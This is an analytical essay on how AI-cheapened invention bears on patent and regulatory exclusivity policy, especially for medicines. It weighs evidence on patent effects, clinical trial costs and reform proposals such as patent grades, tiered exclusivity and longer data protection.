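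Surveys show roughly which industries depend most on patents. Williams reports that Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms in 12 industries which of their inventions from 1981–83 they would not have developed without patents. Patents were essential for 30% or more of inventions only in chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and were of limited importance in seven industries. A larger survey from Yale found that companies generally relied more on secrecy to protect new processes, and on lead time and sales effort to protect new products. Only drugmakers rated patents the most effective protection for both. Companies that benefit from patents have a reason to exaggerate their importance, but that doesn't explain why drugmakers' answers differ so much from other companies' answers.

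Studies of changes in patent law have mostly found no effect on research. In 1988 Japan broadened what a single patent could claim, and about 300 large Japanese manufacturers did not noticeably increase their research. Josh Lerner studied major patent reforms in 60 countries over 150 years. He counted the patents that inventors from each country filed in Britain, where the law was fairly stable, because stronger patents at home give inventors more reason to file there even if they do no more research. Filings in Britain stayed flat or fell after the inventors' own countries strengthened patents.

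Williams argues that these results may understate the effect. Companies develop products for the whole world, so a longer patent in one small country hardly changes what they can earn. A longer patent in a large market like the US would also encourage research by foreign firms, which studies of domestic research leave out.

Other studies have found large effects but also have weaknesses. David Abrams estimated that an extra 114 days of patent term raised American filings by 21%, equivalent to about 66% for a full year. However, much or all of that rise may have come from applicants choosing when to file. A rough calculation from cancer trials by Budish and his colleagues suggests that another year of protection raises research investment by 7–24%. They stress that this rests on the very strong assumption that shorter trials encourage research only by lengthening the effective patent term.

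Bertolotti has since estimated from the 1995 change that making patents 1% longer raises long-run innovation by 0.35%. Adding a year to a 20-year patent would therefore raise it by about 1.8%. On this estimate, the best single term would be 28 years. That figure relies on a model of the whole economy and on research done at the old cost of inventing, so we can't use it to determine the best term once machines do the inventing.

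The example of 50 products a year shows how much depends on the estimate. Another year of exclusivity cost society $5 billion, so the extra products have to be worth at least that much in total to justify it. The table assumes that the number of products rises in line with research.

| Estimated response to one more year | Extra products | What each must be worth to society |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in most studies of law changes | 0 | No value is enough |
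| 1.8%, from Bertolotti | 0.9 | $5.7 billion |
| 7%, the low figure from Budish and colleagues | 3.5 | $1.4 billion |
| 24%, their high figure | 12 | $0.4 billion |

A government could use any of these numbers to defend either a longer or a shorter term. Cheaper invention adds uncertainty. It might make research respond more strongly to the length of the term, by bringing many projects close to breaking even, or less strongly, because companies would go ahead with most projects regardless.

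### Software, machines and medicines

The case for shorter exclusivity is strongest where invention accounts for most of the cost and copying still takes time. It is weaker where companies must spend heavily after the invention, especially if copiers can avoid that spending. The table uses hypothetical figures for three products, again with 10% interest, and assumes that AI makes design or discovery 90% cheaper.

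| Product | Cost and yearly profit | Break-even exclusivity before AI | After AI | What a copier still has to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, all design cost | $20 million, $20 million | 1.1 years | 5 weeks | Reproducing the program |
| Mechanical part, half design and half factory tools | $20 million, $10 million | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | The factory tools |
| Medicine, one-third discovery | $1.5 billion, $300 million | 6.9 years | 4.3 years | A small share of the testing |

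AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for Google's data centres is close to the software case, because Google could use it immediately. The savings would have made the rule worth finding without a patent, and Google could have kept it secret because it did not sell it. A 20-year patent on such a rule would mostly stop other companies from using something that already existed.

The mechanical part is an intermediate case. A rival has to buy its own tools and set up production, which gives the first company some natural protection that helps it recover its design costs. This protection is weak if a large competitor already has the tools.

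AI may erode these natural head starts. Cuntz and colleagues point out that it could make products easier to take apart and copy, which would make companies more dependent on patents. A company that needs five weeks to break even on a program is safe without a patent if a rival needs a year to reproduce it, but not if the rival's software can do so in a weekend, even though inventing has become cheap. AI could also have the opposite effect, by allowing companies to tailor products to each customer in ways that are hard to copy.

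*Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output* (Döttling, Emery and Zhao, 2026) models a company that chooses between AI and human workers, knowing that the law protects only results with enough human input. Companies avoid AI when the law is strict and protection is valuable, but if AI becomes cheap enough, they use it even without protection. Cheap AI then "kills" the intellectual property system, though the system might survive as a subsidy for employing people. *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), a summary from the Daniels School of Business, warns that the patent system could become obsolete as AI improves.

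That conclusion holds when AI lowers the whole cost of innovation, as it may for much software. The medicine in the table still costs $1.05 billion even when discovering it is almost free. Its developer would need more than four years without competing copies, while a competitor that could rely on the developer's tests would spend only a small part of that sum.

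## Why the cost of clinical trials changes the answer for medicines

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to pay to invent a molecule and to prove that it is safe and works. Automated invention makes inventing the molecule cheap, but the proof still requires years of tests on patients. Once one company has the proof, any company that copies the medicine can use it.

### Two kinds of knowledge

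*Does Pharma Need Patents?* (Syed, 2025) treats knowledge of a compound and knowledge of its safety and efficacy in people as two separate products with very different economics. Only about one compound in a thousand gets from the chemists' search into trials, but each attempt is cheap. Syed estimates that one drug in five to ten then succeeds in trials, a higher rate than the 8% given earlier, but each of these attempts costs far more. By Paul and his colleagues' figures, one phase 3 programme costs as much as 11 attempts to discover a candidate.

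Estimates of discovery's share of the total cost vary widely. Syed puts trials at about 70% of development costs, based on the studies the industry prefers, and notes that 13 of the 22 cost studies in a 2021 review left out discovery. The stage costs and success rates given earlier imply that one approved drug takes about 36 discovery projects, which cost $480 million, or 35% of the $1.36 billion total. *Patents, Data Exclusivity, and the Development of New Drugs* (Gaessler and Wagner, 2019) cites a European Commission estimate that research-based drug companies spent 1.5% of their revenue on basic research, including the search for new compounds, and 15.5% on trials, tests and approval. That puts discovery at about 9% of the cost.

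The need for exclusivity depends on the gap between the cost of producing something and the cost of copying it. For the compound, Syed thinks this gap is no wider than in many other industries, where a head start and some secrecy are enough to keep companies inventing. For the trial results, the gap is enormous because regulators let generic manufacturers rely on the original company's data. Syed therefore argues that medicines need special protection because of how governments regulate them, not because of anything peculiar to drugs as a technology. Regulators could close the gap by making every copier run its own trials, but those trials would give patients a placebo to answer a question that doctors have already settled.

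A patent on a molecule protects the trial results only indirectly, by stopping copiers from profiting from the data until the patent expires. This works tolerably when the company that pays for the trials also holds a strong patent. AI can weaken that patent through earlier disclosures and a stricter test for obviousness, while the trials cost as much as before.

Syed goes further and argues that companies need no patents on compounds at all, provided a revised regulatory exclusivity protects the trial results. This argument is less convincing for small firms that only do discovery, because an unpatented idea is hard to sell. Patents also discourage rivals from duplicating trials. It is useful for many laboratories to search for a molecule in parallel, but if two companies run the same phase 3 trial, one of the trials is wasted. The ordinary five-year exclusivity in the United States does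 not discourage this duplication, since a rival may still run its own trials on the same drug.

### Roin's argument about unpatentable drugs

Roin (2009), in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability*, worked out what happens when a promising drug cannot get a patent. His argument runs as follows:

1. A drug is of little value to the public until trials have shown that it is safe and effective.
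2. Trials cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and generic manufacturers do not have to repeat them.
3. A company will therefore rarely pay for trials unless a patent holds back generics.
4. Patent law asks whether the idea for the drug was new and not obvious. It ignores how much the drug will cost to develop.
5. Some drugs therefore cannot get a strong patent, and there is little reason to think that they are worse than the drugs that can.
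6. Companies drop these drugs, and patients never get them.

Drugs lose their novelty in ordinary ways. University researchers publish early because their careers depend on it. Companies file very broad applications to claim a large family of compounds, then give up most of the family as their research narrows. The published application can still block a later patent on any compound it disclosed.

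A court is more likely to call a drug obvious if chemists had good reason to expect it to work, so the candidates that look most promising at the start can be the hardest to patent. Every advance in predicting which molecules will work therefore adds to the drugs that companies cannot patent. Roin made this argument about ordinary pharmacology, but software that reliably predicts a molecule's activity would take the effect to its extreme.

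Roin found that companies check the patent position of their drug candidates at least three times before trials begin, and often abandon promising ones when it is weak. This is believable because dropping a candidate costs little at that stage. Roin accepts that nobody can know how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked, because nobody tested them in trials.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that companies need a patent, because regulatory exclusivity also delays generics. Darrow and Mai (2022) cite a count of at least 26 drugs with new active ingredients that companies launched in the United States with regulatory exclusivity but no listed patent. So some companies will accept about six years of protection. But 26 is very few compared with the 1,102 new small-molecule drugs from 1985–2014 in Budish, Durvasula and colleagues (2025), *Missing Markets for Innovation*, and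 the 26 may have been unusually cheap to test.

Darrow and Mai also quote two older surveys that support Roin. In one, British researchers estimated that about 60% of drug research depended on patents. In the other, about 90% of the pharmaceutical innovations studied would not have reached the market without patents. Both surveys appeared before 1984, when Congress created modern regulatory exclusivity, so they compare patents with almost no protection.

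#### Millions of disclosed molecules

Roin described how earlier publications can unintentionally prevent some drugs from being patented. Publishing machine-made structures in bulk could do the same to most of the good drug candidates for a protein. A list of 30 million structures would not help rivals at first, because it would not show which one to test. But after a company had spent ten years finding out, the list could still invalidate its patent.

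Companies would choose worse molecules in response. Suppose a molecule on a public list has a 10% chance of approval and would earn $300 million a year. In the US it would get about six years without copies, worth $1.35 billion at launch at a 10% discount rate. An undisclosed molecule with the same annual earnings could be patented and get 12.3 years, worth $2.12 billion. If the trials cost the same, the company does better with the undisclosed molecule as long as its chance of approval is above 6.4%. It could therefore rationally choose a molecule more than a third less likely to help patients in order to get the patent.

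The company could also use its software to find a close relative of the listed molecule. That might work, but the list may include the relative too, and a court might treat the listed molecule as the lead compound and rule the change obvious.

Losing the patent could also cancel out the benefit of cheaper discovery. The hypothetical medicine from earlier cost $1.5 billion to develop and would need to earn at least $212 million a year with 12.3 years of exclusivity. If discovery, a third of that cost, became 90% cheaper, the threshold would fall to $148 million and companies would develop more drugs. If the company also lost its patent and had only six years of exclusivity, the threshold would rise to $233 million. American companies would then develop fewer small-molecule drugs than before AI. The loss would be much smaller for biologics and for drugs sold in Europe.

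### Two molecules from the same batch

Even a molecule with a sound patent gets little protection if its developer tests other molecules first. Suppose a company's software designs a batch of asthma molecules, and the company files a separate patent application on each of the best ones in year 0. One of them enters trials in year 2. Testing takes seven years and the FDA's review takes one, so the drug reaches the market in year 10 with 10 years of patent left. Patent term restoration raises the remaining term to the 14-year cap.

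The company cannot afford to test everything at once, so another molecule from the batch does not enter trials until year 10. It is just as good and takes just as long to test, but it reaches the market in year 18 with two years of patent left. Restoration adds 4.5 years, for a total of 6.5. If the company had claimed both molecules in one patent, the later drug would have had no restoration, because US law allows only one extension per patent.

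| Molecule | Reaches the market | Patent left at approval | Total protection, US | Total protection, EU (existing rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested early | Year 10 | 10 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| Tested late | Year 18 | 2 years | 6.5 years | 10 years |
| No patent | Year 10 or 18 | None | about 6 years | 10 years |

The late molecule's patent adds about half a year of protection in the United States and none in Europe, where regulatory exclusivity lasts longer than the patent. Any molecule that enters trials after year 12 will reach the market after its patent has expired. Patenting a large batch therefore gives most of the molecules little extra protection unless the company can also pay to test them quickly.

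The company could instead keep the late molecule secret and file in year 8. If nobody else found it, the drug would get 14 years of protection, worth $2.26 billion at launch on the same assumptions, compared with $1.43 billion for 6.5 years. If somebody published the structure in the meantime, the company would still have regulatory exclusivity worth $1.35 billion, only slightly less than filing early. The greater danger is that a rival might patent the molecule. If that would leave the company with nothing, waiting is worth more on average than filing early as long as the risk is below about 36%. Nearly all companies now file before trials begin, but cheap discovery could make waiting more or less attractive, since companies would have more candidates to queue and more rivals who might find them.

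### Evidence from cancer trials of different lengths

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives a formula for the effect that the late molecule illustrates. Let δ be the value today of one dollar of benefit next year, after allowing for interest and the risk that a better drug arrives. If a patent has n years left when the drug reaches the market, the company's monopoly covers a share 1 − δⁿ of the drug's useful life, measured in present value. With δ at 0.95, that share is 40% if ten years are left and 10% if two are left. Long trials also make a drug less attractive to society, because its benefits come later, but they reduce the company's incentive faster.

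Cancer offers a way to test this. Companies usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longer for cancers that patients survive longer. The study compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed the men for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

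To see whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with patients' survival rates. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients with metastatic cancer, about 10% of whom live five years, and just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom do. More than 17,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had returned, and only about 500 aimed at preventing cancer. According to The Journalist's Resource, the estimated amount of research is 8.7% lower where five-year survival is ten percentage points higher.

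Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, so the study made two further comparisons. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators routinely accept a change in blood cell counts instead of survival as evidence, so trials in patients with a good outlook need not take longer. In these cancers, research did not fall as survival rose. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003 survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest. The second comparison was between public and private funders. Both favoured short trials, but private funders did so significantly more.

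All six cancer-prevention drugs and technologies that the FDA had approved relied on either a substitute measure for survival or publicly funded trials. Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost an estimated 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

The results cannot separate the effect of limited patent life from impatience among managers and investors, who might neglect an 18-year project even if its patent never expired. If impatience is the main cause, longer exclusivity would help much less than the patent explanation suggests. Blood cancers may also differ from solid tumours in ways that make mild cases easier to treat. Either way, shorter trials should bring more research, so the study is stronger evidence for speeding up trials than for lengthening patents.

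### Evidence from patents struck down during development

Gaessler and Wagner came closer to isolating the effect of exclusivity. Anyone can challenge a European patent at the European Patent Office within nine months of its grant. If the challenge succeeds while a drug is still in development, the company can expect only regulatory exclusivity in Europe. The loss depends on how many years the patent would have outlasted regulatory exclusivity, so it varies a great deal between projects. It was zero in about 45% of the cases.

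The data cover 920 drug candidates and 2,788 projects, because many candidates were in trials for several diseases. When the patent office upheld every challenged patent, 36% of projects ended in approval, compared with 29% when it struck down or narrowed at least one. This gap may overstate the effect of the patent decisions, because companies defend the patents on their best drugs harder. Gaessler and Wagner therefore used the fact that the examiner who granted a patent sometimes sits on the panel that hears the challenge. Panels with that examiner are about five percentage points less likely to strike the patent down or narrow it. Who sits on the panel has nothing to do with how good the drug is, so the assignment is somewhat random.

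On this method, each lost year of exclusivity lowered a project's chance of approval by 3.5 percentage points, from an average of 30.5%, and its chance of moving to the next stage by 4.7 points, from 50.7%. The effect was larger when companies lost the patent before phase 2, with most of the spending still ahead, and for big companies with other projects to turn to. *Patents, data exclusivity and the development of new drugs*, Gaessler and Wagner's later summary of the journal version, puts the effect at about 16% per lost year, compared with about 11% implied by the working paper's figures.

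The estimate of 3.5 points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 6.8. If the estimate is right, losing six years of protection, as an American tablet without a patent would, lowers the chance of approval by 21 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a one-point drop to complete abandonment.

The average may be too low or too high. The measured loss of exclusivity applied only to Europe, so losing it everywhere should have a larger effect. The drugs were also more valuable than most, since people rarely challenge patents of little value, and companies are slower to give up on valuable drugs. The study also leaves out projects that companies never started because they expected weak protection, which is the group that Roin worries about most. On the other hand, a successful challenge in Europe can cast doubt on the American patent, in which case companies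 were reacting to a bigger loss than the one in the data. And when a large company drops one drug for another, patients lose only the difference between the two, which may be small.

### Evidence from new uses of old drugs

The 2025 study by Budish and colleagues examines what happens to new uses for drugs already on the market when protection disappears altogether. The FDA approved metformin as Glucophage for diabetes in 1995, and generics arrived in 2002. Around then, cancer doctors noticed signs that it might treat or prevent cancer, but no company would pay for a trial.

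A company could probably have patented the use of metformin to treat cancer, but it could not have enforced the patent. Generic manufacturers can sell metformin for diabetes, doctors can prescribe it for anything, and the company cannot tell why a patient is taking a pill. The only people it could clearly sue would be cancer patients. Before generic versions of a drug are sold, one company sells every pill, so it profits from every use.

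If exclusivity drives research, new uses for a drug should become rare once generics arrive, and they do. For 990 small-molecule drugs approved between 1985 and 2014, the FDA approved 511 new uses, about 95% of them before exclusivity ended. Clinical trials and privately funded papers on the drugs also declined, while publicly funded papers held steady at about ten a year per drug.

Two findings count against the possibility that companies had simply run out of ideas by then, or had hurried the good ones through in time. First, approvals of combination pills, which contain the old drug and another and get their own protection, more than doubled in the year exclusivity ended. Second, drugs gained about 0.02 more new uses for each extra year of exclusivity, a rise of about 4% on the average of 0.52 per drug. This lies between Bertolotti's 1.8% for innovation in general and the 7–23% that the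 study cites from the cancer trials.

The study's main estimate of missing treatments extrapolates from this slope. Five more years of exclusivity would add 0.1 uses per drug, and 20 more years would add 0.4. The FDA has approved roughly 2,000 comparable drugs since 1962, which gives 200 to 800 missing uses. To value them, the study assumes that a typical new drug gives 10,000 patients a year an extra year of healthy life, worth $100,000 per patient, and that a new use is worth half as much as a new drug. This comes to $500 million a year per use and $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion in total.

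The collapse after generics arrive is solid evidence, but the estimate of 200 to 800 missing approvals is much weaker. The length of exclusivity is not random, although the result holds when the researchers ignore secondary patents. A company may rush its most promising drugs through trials, so the drugs with more patent life may also have more potential uses. Nearly three-quarters of the drugs had no new use, and there is no direct evidence of what another 20 years of exclusivity would do. Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, so some of the missing approvals do not represent missing treatment. The study covers no biologics.

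AI makes this gap more important, because software can now rank every approved drug against every disease, as it did when it picked adalimumab for Castleman's disease. Many of the best matches will be old drugs with generic copies. Doctors may try a few on patients who have no other treatment options, but on this evidence companies will rarely pay to test whether they work.

### Whether AI will make trials cheaper

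All these arguments are weaker if AI also cuts the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective. It could do this by selecting better candidates for trials, choosing patients more carefully, or making each trial smaller.

#### Better candidates

Better candidates save money because companies pay for fewer failures. At the stage costs given earlier, raising the share of drugs that pass phase 1 from 52% to 88%, the rate in the early count of AI-discovered molecules, would cut trial spending per approved drug by only about 10%, because phase 1 is cheap. If the share passing phase 2 also rose from 29% to 40%, the total saving would be 23%, but the 40% figure comes from just ten molecules.

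#### Choosing patients

Enrolling only the patients who are likely to respond to a drug can make its trial much smaller. Suppose a drug works in a third of the people with a disease and does nothing for the rest. If a trial enrols everybody, the average effect is only a third of the effect in responders, so the trial needs about nine times as many patients as one that enrols responders alone. A model that could identify responders in advance could cut a trial from 900 patients to 100, although doctors would still have to screen about 300 people to find them. But the company can then sell the drug to only a third as many patients, so its yearly profits fall along with its costs, and it may need just as much exclusivity as before.

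#### Smaller and shared trials

A model can also make a trial smaller by predicting how each participant would fare without the drug. Researchers then compare each patient's outcome with the forecast, which removes some of the variation that hides the drug's effect. If the forecasts have a correlation of ρ with the real outcomes, the trial needs 1 − ρ² times as many patients, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts the number by a quarter. The European Medicines Agency accepted such a method in 2022. In 2025 it accepted an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. More consistent scoring should reduce the number of patients needed too.

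The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety or effectiveness. It asks them to define what the model is for, judge how much harm a wrong answer could do, and show that the model is reliable enough for that purpose. It does not cover the use of AI in drug discovery. Regulators are willing to accept models as part of the evidence, but companies still have to test drugs in people.

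*Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (2025) used a very large set of past trials to find what makes them slow. The most important factor was whether the drug treated cancer, partly because researchers have to follow cancer patients for so long. Trials run by universities and governments also tended to take longer than those run by companies. A model like this helps a company plan a trial, but it does not shorten the time needed to see how patients' diseases progress. The researchers recommend newer designs, such as platform trials, which test several drugs in one trial.

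Platform trials are useful when there are many candidates for the same disease. The 20 hypothetical lung drugs described earlier would need 6,400 patients in separate trials. If half of those patients received a placebo, a platform trial with one shared placebo group of 700 would need about 3,900. However, the companies would have to agree on a common design and accept that doctors could compare their drugs directly.

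So far there is little sign that trials are getting cheaper. Rentosertib's phase 3 should take about as long as an ordinary one, and trials of drugs from today's much stronger models have barely begun.

### How far trial costs would have to fall

Suppose lawmakers want to shorten exclusivity without losing any drug that companies would develop today. The hardest case is a drug that only just breaks even with the 12.3 years of exclusivity that the asthma tablet gets. The break-even formula, with 10% interest, shows how much cheaper its development would have to become. The table assumes that AI makes discovery 90% cheaper and shows how far all other costs, which are mostly trials, would still have to fall. The last column also assumes that faster invention replaces 10% of drugs with something better each year.

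| Exclusivity | Discovery was a third of the cost | Discovery was a tenth of the cost | A tenth, with faster replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 years (no change) | No fall needed | No fall needed | 29% |
| 10 years | No fall needed | 2% | 33% |
| 6 years | 9% | 30% | 46% |
| 3 years | 50% | 60% | 66% |

Cutting exclusivity to ten years looks fairly safe unless new drugs also become obsolete faster, because companies discount distant profits so heavily that the last two years add little to their incentive to invest. Six years is about what an American tablet without a patent gets now, and whether a cut that deep is safe depends almost entirely on the cost of trials. That cost would have to fall by 9% if discovery makes up a third of the cost of developing a drug, and by nearly half if discovery makes up a tenth and drugs are replaced quickly.

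The savings described above do not clearly reach that level. If the early success rates of AI-discovered drugs held up, they would cut trial spending by 23%. Halving the size of every phase 3 trial as well would bring the total cut to about 41%, which is enough for six years in two of the three cases. Better success rates would also reduce the number of discovery projects needed, but with discovery already 90% cheaper, this would save little more.

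These figures describe an average drug, and trial costs will not fall evenly. A drug for an infection can show its effect within days, and better software could make such trials very small. Trials of drugs to prevent dementia or cancer still have to continue until people fall ill, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of the disease instead. If lawmakers set one shorter period of protection based on average savings, they would most discourage the slow trials, which private companies already neglect.

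## Proposals for changing patents and exclusivity periods

Cutting every drug's protection by the same amount would discourage long trials most, so reformers have looked for rules that treat medicines differently or rely less on patents. To see how these rules would work, suppose software finds a molecule for almost nothing, and a company needs $1 billion to test it, counting failures and the cost of capital up to launch. The drug would earn $200 million a year in the United States until copies arrived. At 10% interest, the company would need 6.9 years without copies to break even.

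With a sound patent, the drug would get the same 12.3 years as the asthma tablet, and the company would gain about $415 million. With no patent, the drug would get about six years of regulatory exclusivity. The company would lose about $100 million, so it would drop the drug. A patent on such a molecule is doubtful because it may not have been conceived by a person, a standard model might have made it obvious, or somebody may already have listed it online.

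### Letting owners file without naming an inventor

Goldstein and Holman want Congress to remove the inventorship trap, in which software contributed too much to an invention and nobody can correct the patent. They would change "individual" to "inventive entity" in the Patent Act's definition of an inventor and repeal the section that requires inventors' names and oaths. The legal owner of an invention could then apply for a patent even if no person had signed it over.

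They considered a smaller fix, a rule that an AI system's uncorrected contribution cannot invalidate a patent. They rejected it because it would tempt people who had conceived nothing to exaggerate what they did.

Under their main proposal, the test molecule gets its patent and its 12.3 years if it is also new and not obvious. The change would not help if the molecule were already on a public list or if a standard model would have found it. Courts will probably accept a human inventor for most drugs anyway, so the change would mainly help inventions like the heat-stable chitinase.

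Allowing patents without a human inventor would also leave open who owns what a machine finds. Today ownership starts with the inventor and usually passes to an employer. Without an inventor, the company that ran the software, the developer that trained it and the supplier of the data could all claim the molecule. Contracts would settle most of these disputes, but AI developers usually write them. Europe would still require a human inventor, and a company that had told the American patent office that no person invented its molecule could hardly name one in a European application.

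The Constitution may be another obstacle, because it lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "inventors", and James Madison defended that power by referring to the claims of individuals. But the Federal Circuit based its ruling against Thaler on the wording of the Patent Act alone, so Congress can probably still change the law.

### What the TRIPS agreement allows

Congress has less freedom to shorten or weaken patents. The TRIPS agreement, the intellectual property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires patents to last at least 20 years from filing. In 2000 the WTO ruled against Canada because some of its older patents, which ran for 17 years from grant, expired less than 20 years after filing.

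TRIPS also requires countries to offer patents in all fields of technology without discriminating between them. Syed thinks that abolishing drug patents would probably break this rule, and Roin thinks that even a special exemption in favour of drugs might. But a WTO panel accepted in 2000 that countries may address problems that arise only with certain products, and it let Canada allow generic manufacturers to prepare their applications before a patent expired. Roin adds that American law already treats drugs specially by extending their patents, and that no country had challenged this by 2009.

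Only a member government can bring a case, and if it wins, the WTO can at most authorise trade sanctions. The WTO's appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses can stall by appealing.

Governments have more freedom with regulatory exclusivity than with patents. TRIPS requires them to protect companies' secret test data against unfair commercial use, but it does not say for how long. Other trade agreements do, and the United States has promised several partners, including Canada and Mexico, at least five years for new drugs. Lawmakers can therefore tailor protection to each medicine more easily through the drug regulator than through the patent office.

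### A weaker right for AI-generated inventions

A country could create a separate right for AI-generated inventions, with a shorter term or weaker remedies, on the reasoning that inventions made by machines need less incentive than those made by people. The British government consulted the public on a new type of protection in 2021 and decided the next year not to change patent law.

A short right that runs from filing is nearly useless for a medicine. The asthma tablet reaches the market 12.7 years after filing, so a ten-year right would expire before anyone could buy the drug. With only regulatory exclusivity, the company would drop the test molecule. A right that began at approval would work, but it would amount to regulatory exclusivity.

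*AI-Generated Inventions* opposes a separate system, partly because applicants would hide the AI's role. A company could name a chemist as the inventor and get an ordinary patent. For the test molecule, that patent is worth about $500 million more than having none. Patent offices would struggle to notice, since applicants rarely explain how they found a molecule.

The TRIPS agreement also limits what a country could do, because it makes no exception for inventions made by machines. A government might argue that something without an inventor is not an "invention" under the treaty, and then protect it however it liked. That argument would let it create a weaker right for results that cannot be patented, but not limit patentable inventions to that weaker right.

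### Patent grades

Baharad and Parchomovsky, two legal scholars, proposed in 2025 that patent examiners grade every invention they approve from 1 to 5, based on how new, useful and non-obvious it is. The grade would set the length of the patent.

| Grade | Patent term from filing | Protection for the test molecule after approval | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4, 8 or 12 years | about 6 years, from regulatory exclusivity | −$100 million |
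| 4 | 16 years | 8.3 years | +$130 million |
| 5 | 20 years | 12.3 years | +$415 million |

The last two columns are based on the asthma tablet's timetable and the assumption that patent term restoration stays as it is. Owners of low-grade patents also could not stop a rival's sales before trial and would collect smaller damages.

The proposal has attractions outside medicine. At present an inventor gains little by improving an invention once it is good enough to patent, because every patent has the same term. Courts invalidate about half of litigated patents, and a small business accused of infringement could see from the published grade whether the patent is likely to be upheld. Minor patents would also expire sooner and so block less of the work that builds on them.

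The test molecule would probably get a low grade, since a routine run of the software found it and nobody would know at filing whether the molecule helped patients. The company would then drop it. Grades reward the size of the idea, but almost all the cost of developing a medicine comes later.

Grading would probably cost more than Baharad and Parchomovsky think. They expect it to cost almost nothing, because examiners already know how good an invention is by the time they approve it. But by one estimate they cite, an examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, and moving from grade 3 to grade 4 would be worth about $230 million to the company with the test molecule. Applicants would fight over grades as hard as they now fight over whether they get a patent at all.

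Every grade except the top one would also fall short of the 20-year minimum term in TRIPS. A government could achieve part of the same effect by charging higher renewal fees on low-grade patents, which would lead many owners to let them lapse.

### Exclusivity that shrinks as AI saves money

Villarreal (2026), in *AI in Pharmaceutical Research and Development*, proposes that Congress sort drugs into tiers of regulatory exclusivity according to how much time and money AI measurably saved. Companies that saved more would get shorter protection, and buyers would get generics and biosimilars sooner.

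In 2020 Kimball, Ragavan and Vegas asked whether biologics still needed the 12 years of exclusivity that Congress had thought necessary a decade earlier. Kimball was a vice president of the Association for Accessible Medicines, a trade group for makers of generics and biosimilars, whose members would gain from a shorter period. *AI (Re)Defining Pharmaceutical Exclusivities* (2022) went further and argued that AI, biological markers of disease and new communications technology had already made trials quicker and cheaper, though the evidence for that is still thin.

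Any workable version would have to count only savings in trials, which would let the test molecule keep its full period. If the government counted savings in discovery, the molecule would fall into the lowest tier, although its developer still has to pay $1 billion.

Even then, the tiers would affect the wrong drugs. A small molecule with a strong patent has about 12 years of protection and gains little from its five years of regulatory exclusivity, so cutting those years would not bring copies any sooner. The cut would hurt only drugs with weak patents or none. If the lowest tier halved the five years, an unpatented test molecule would have about 3.5 years without copies, and the company's loss would grow from $100 million to about $410 million. The cut would also conflict with trade agreements that promise five years.

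The saving is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a project would have cost without AI. For rentosertib's discovery, the saving ranges from one to three years depending on the baseline. Companies would argue for the baseline that made their savings look smallest, and some would hide their use of AI or avoid it.

### Rewarding the company that completes the trials

Roin proposes that Congress lengthen regulatory exclusivity to between 10 and 14 years for any drug that completes the full set of trials, whether or not it has a patent. Companies told Roin that they generally want at least ten years of exclusivity to invest in a drug, and that the seven years for orphan drugs is only sometimes enough.

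The company would develop the test molecule on these terms. Ten years without copies would leave it about $260 million ahead, and it would not matter whether the molecule was obvious, who conceived it or whether it had appeared on a list. The company could choose the candidate most likely to help patients, even if another was easier to patent.

Roin first considered making such drugs patentable again by relaxing the novelty and obviousness rules. But companies might have used the looser rules to extend old monopolies. The change might also have been unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has said that Congress may not use patents to remove existing knowledge from the public domain.

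Without a patent, two companies might run the same trials in a race for approval. Since nobody can start a trial without the FDA's permission, Roin suggests that the agency give permission to one company at a time and let another take over if the first fails to develop the drug. Roin would also give longer exclusivity to drugs that need longer and costlier trials, the reverse of what patents do. That would help the dementia drug with 14 years of trials, but it would give companies less reason to find faster ways of testing.

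The main objection to a ten-year minimum is the cost to buyers. Researchers measured how long roughly 780 drugs were sold without a copy, and for 121 of them it was less than seven years. A ten-year minimum would have kept copies of those drugs off the market for at least three years longer, including drugs that companies were willing to develop without it. Congress could limit the longer period to drugs without a strong patent, but somebody would have to decide which patents were strong before any court had ruled on them.

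#### Choosing between a patent and exclusivity

Syed would have companies give up their patents in return for exclusivity over their trial data. A company that had never filed for a patent could get the same protection. A new "testing exclusivity", starting when trials begin, would stop rivals from overtaking the company with the same or a very similar drug. Important drugs, including those that finished close behind the first in a new class, would get stronger protection than minor variations on existing ones. When the exclusivity ended, the company would have to release its trial data, which it can now keep secret.

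Syed prefers a voluntary exchange to abolishing drug patents, partly because of TRIPS and partly because patents give inventors an alternative if the regulator's terms are poor. The choice could benefit both sides. Suppose the test molecule's patent has a 50% chance of surviving a challenge, and copies arrive after six years if it doesn't. On average, the drug would go 9.2 years without a copy. A company that discounts distant profits would be equally happy with 8.7 guaranteed years, so an exclusivity period between 8.7 and 9.2 years would suit the company and still bring copies slightly sooner on average.

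The weakness of letting companies choose between patents and exclusivity is that they know their own patents best. Those with strong patents would keep them and those with weak ones would take the exclusivity, so copies of some drugs would arrive later than they do now. Syed would counter this by making patents less useful, mainly by ending the rule that delays a generic's approval when the patent owner sues.

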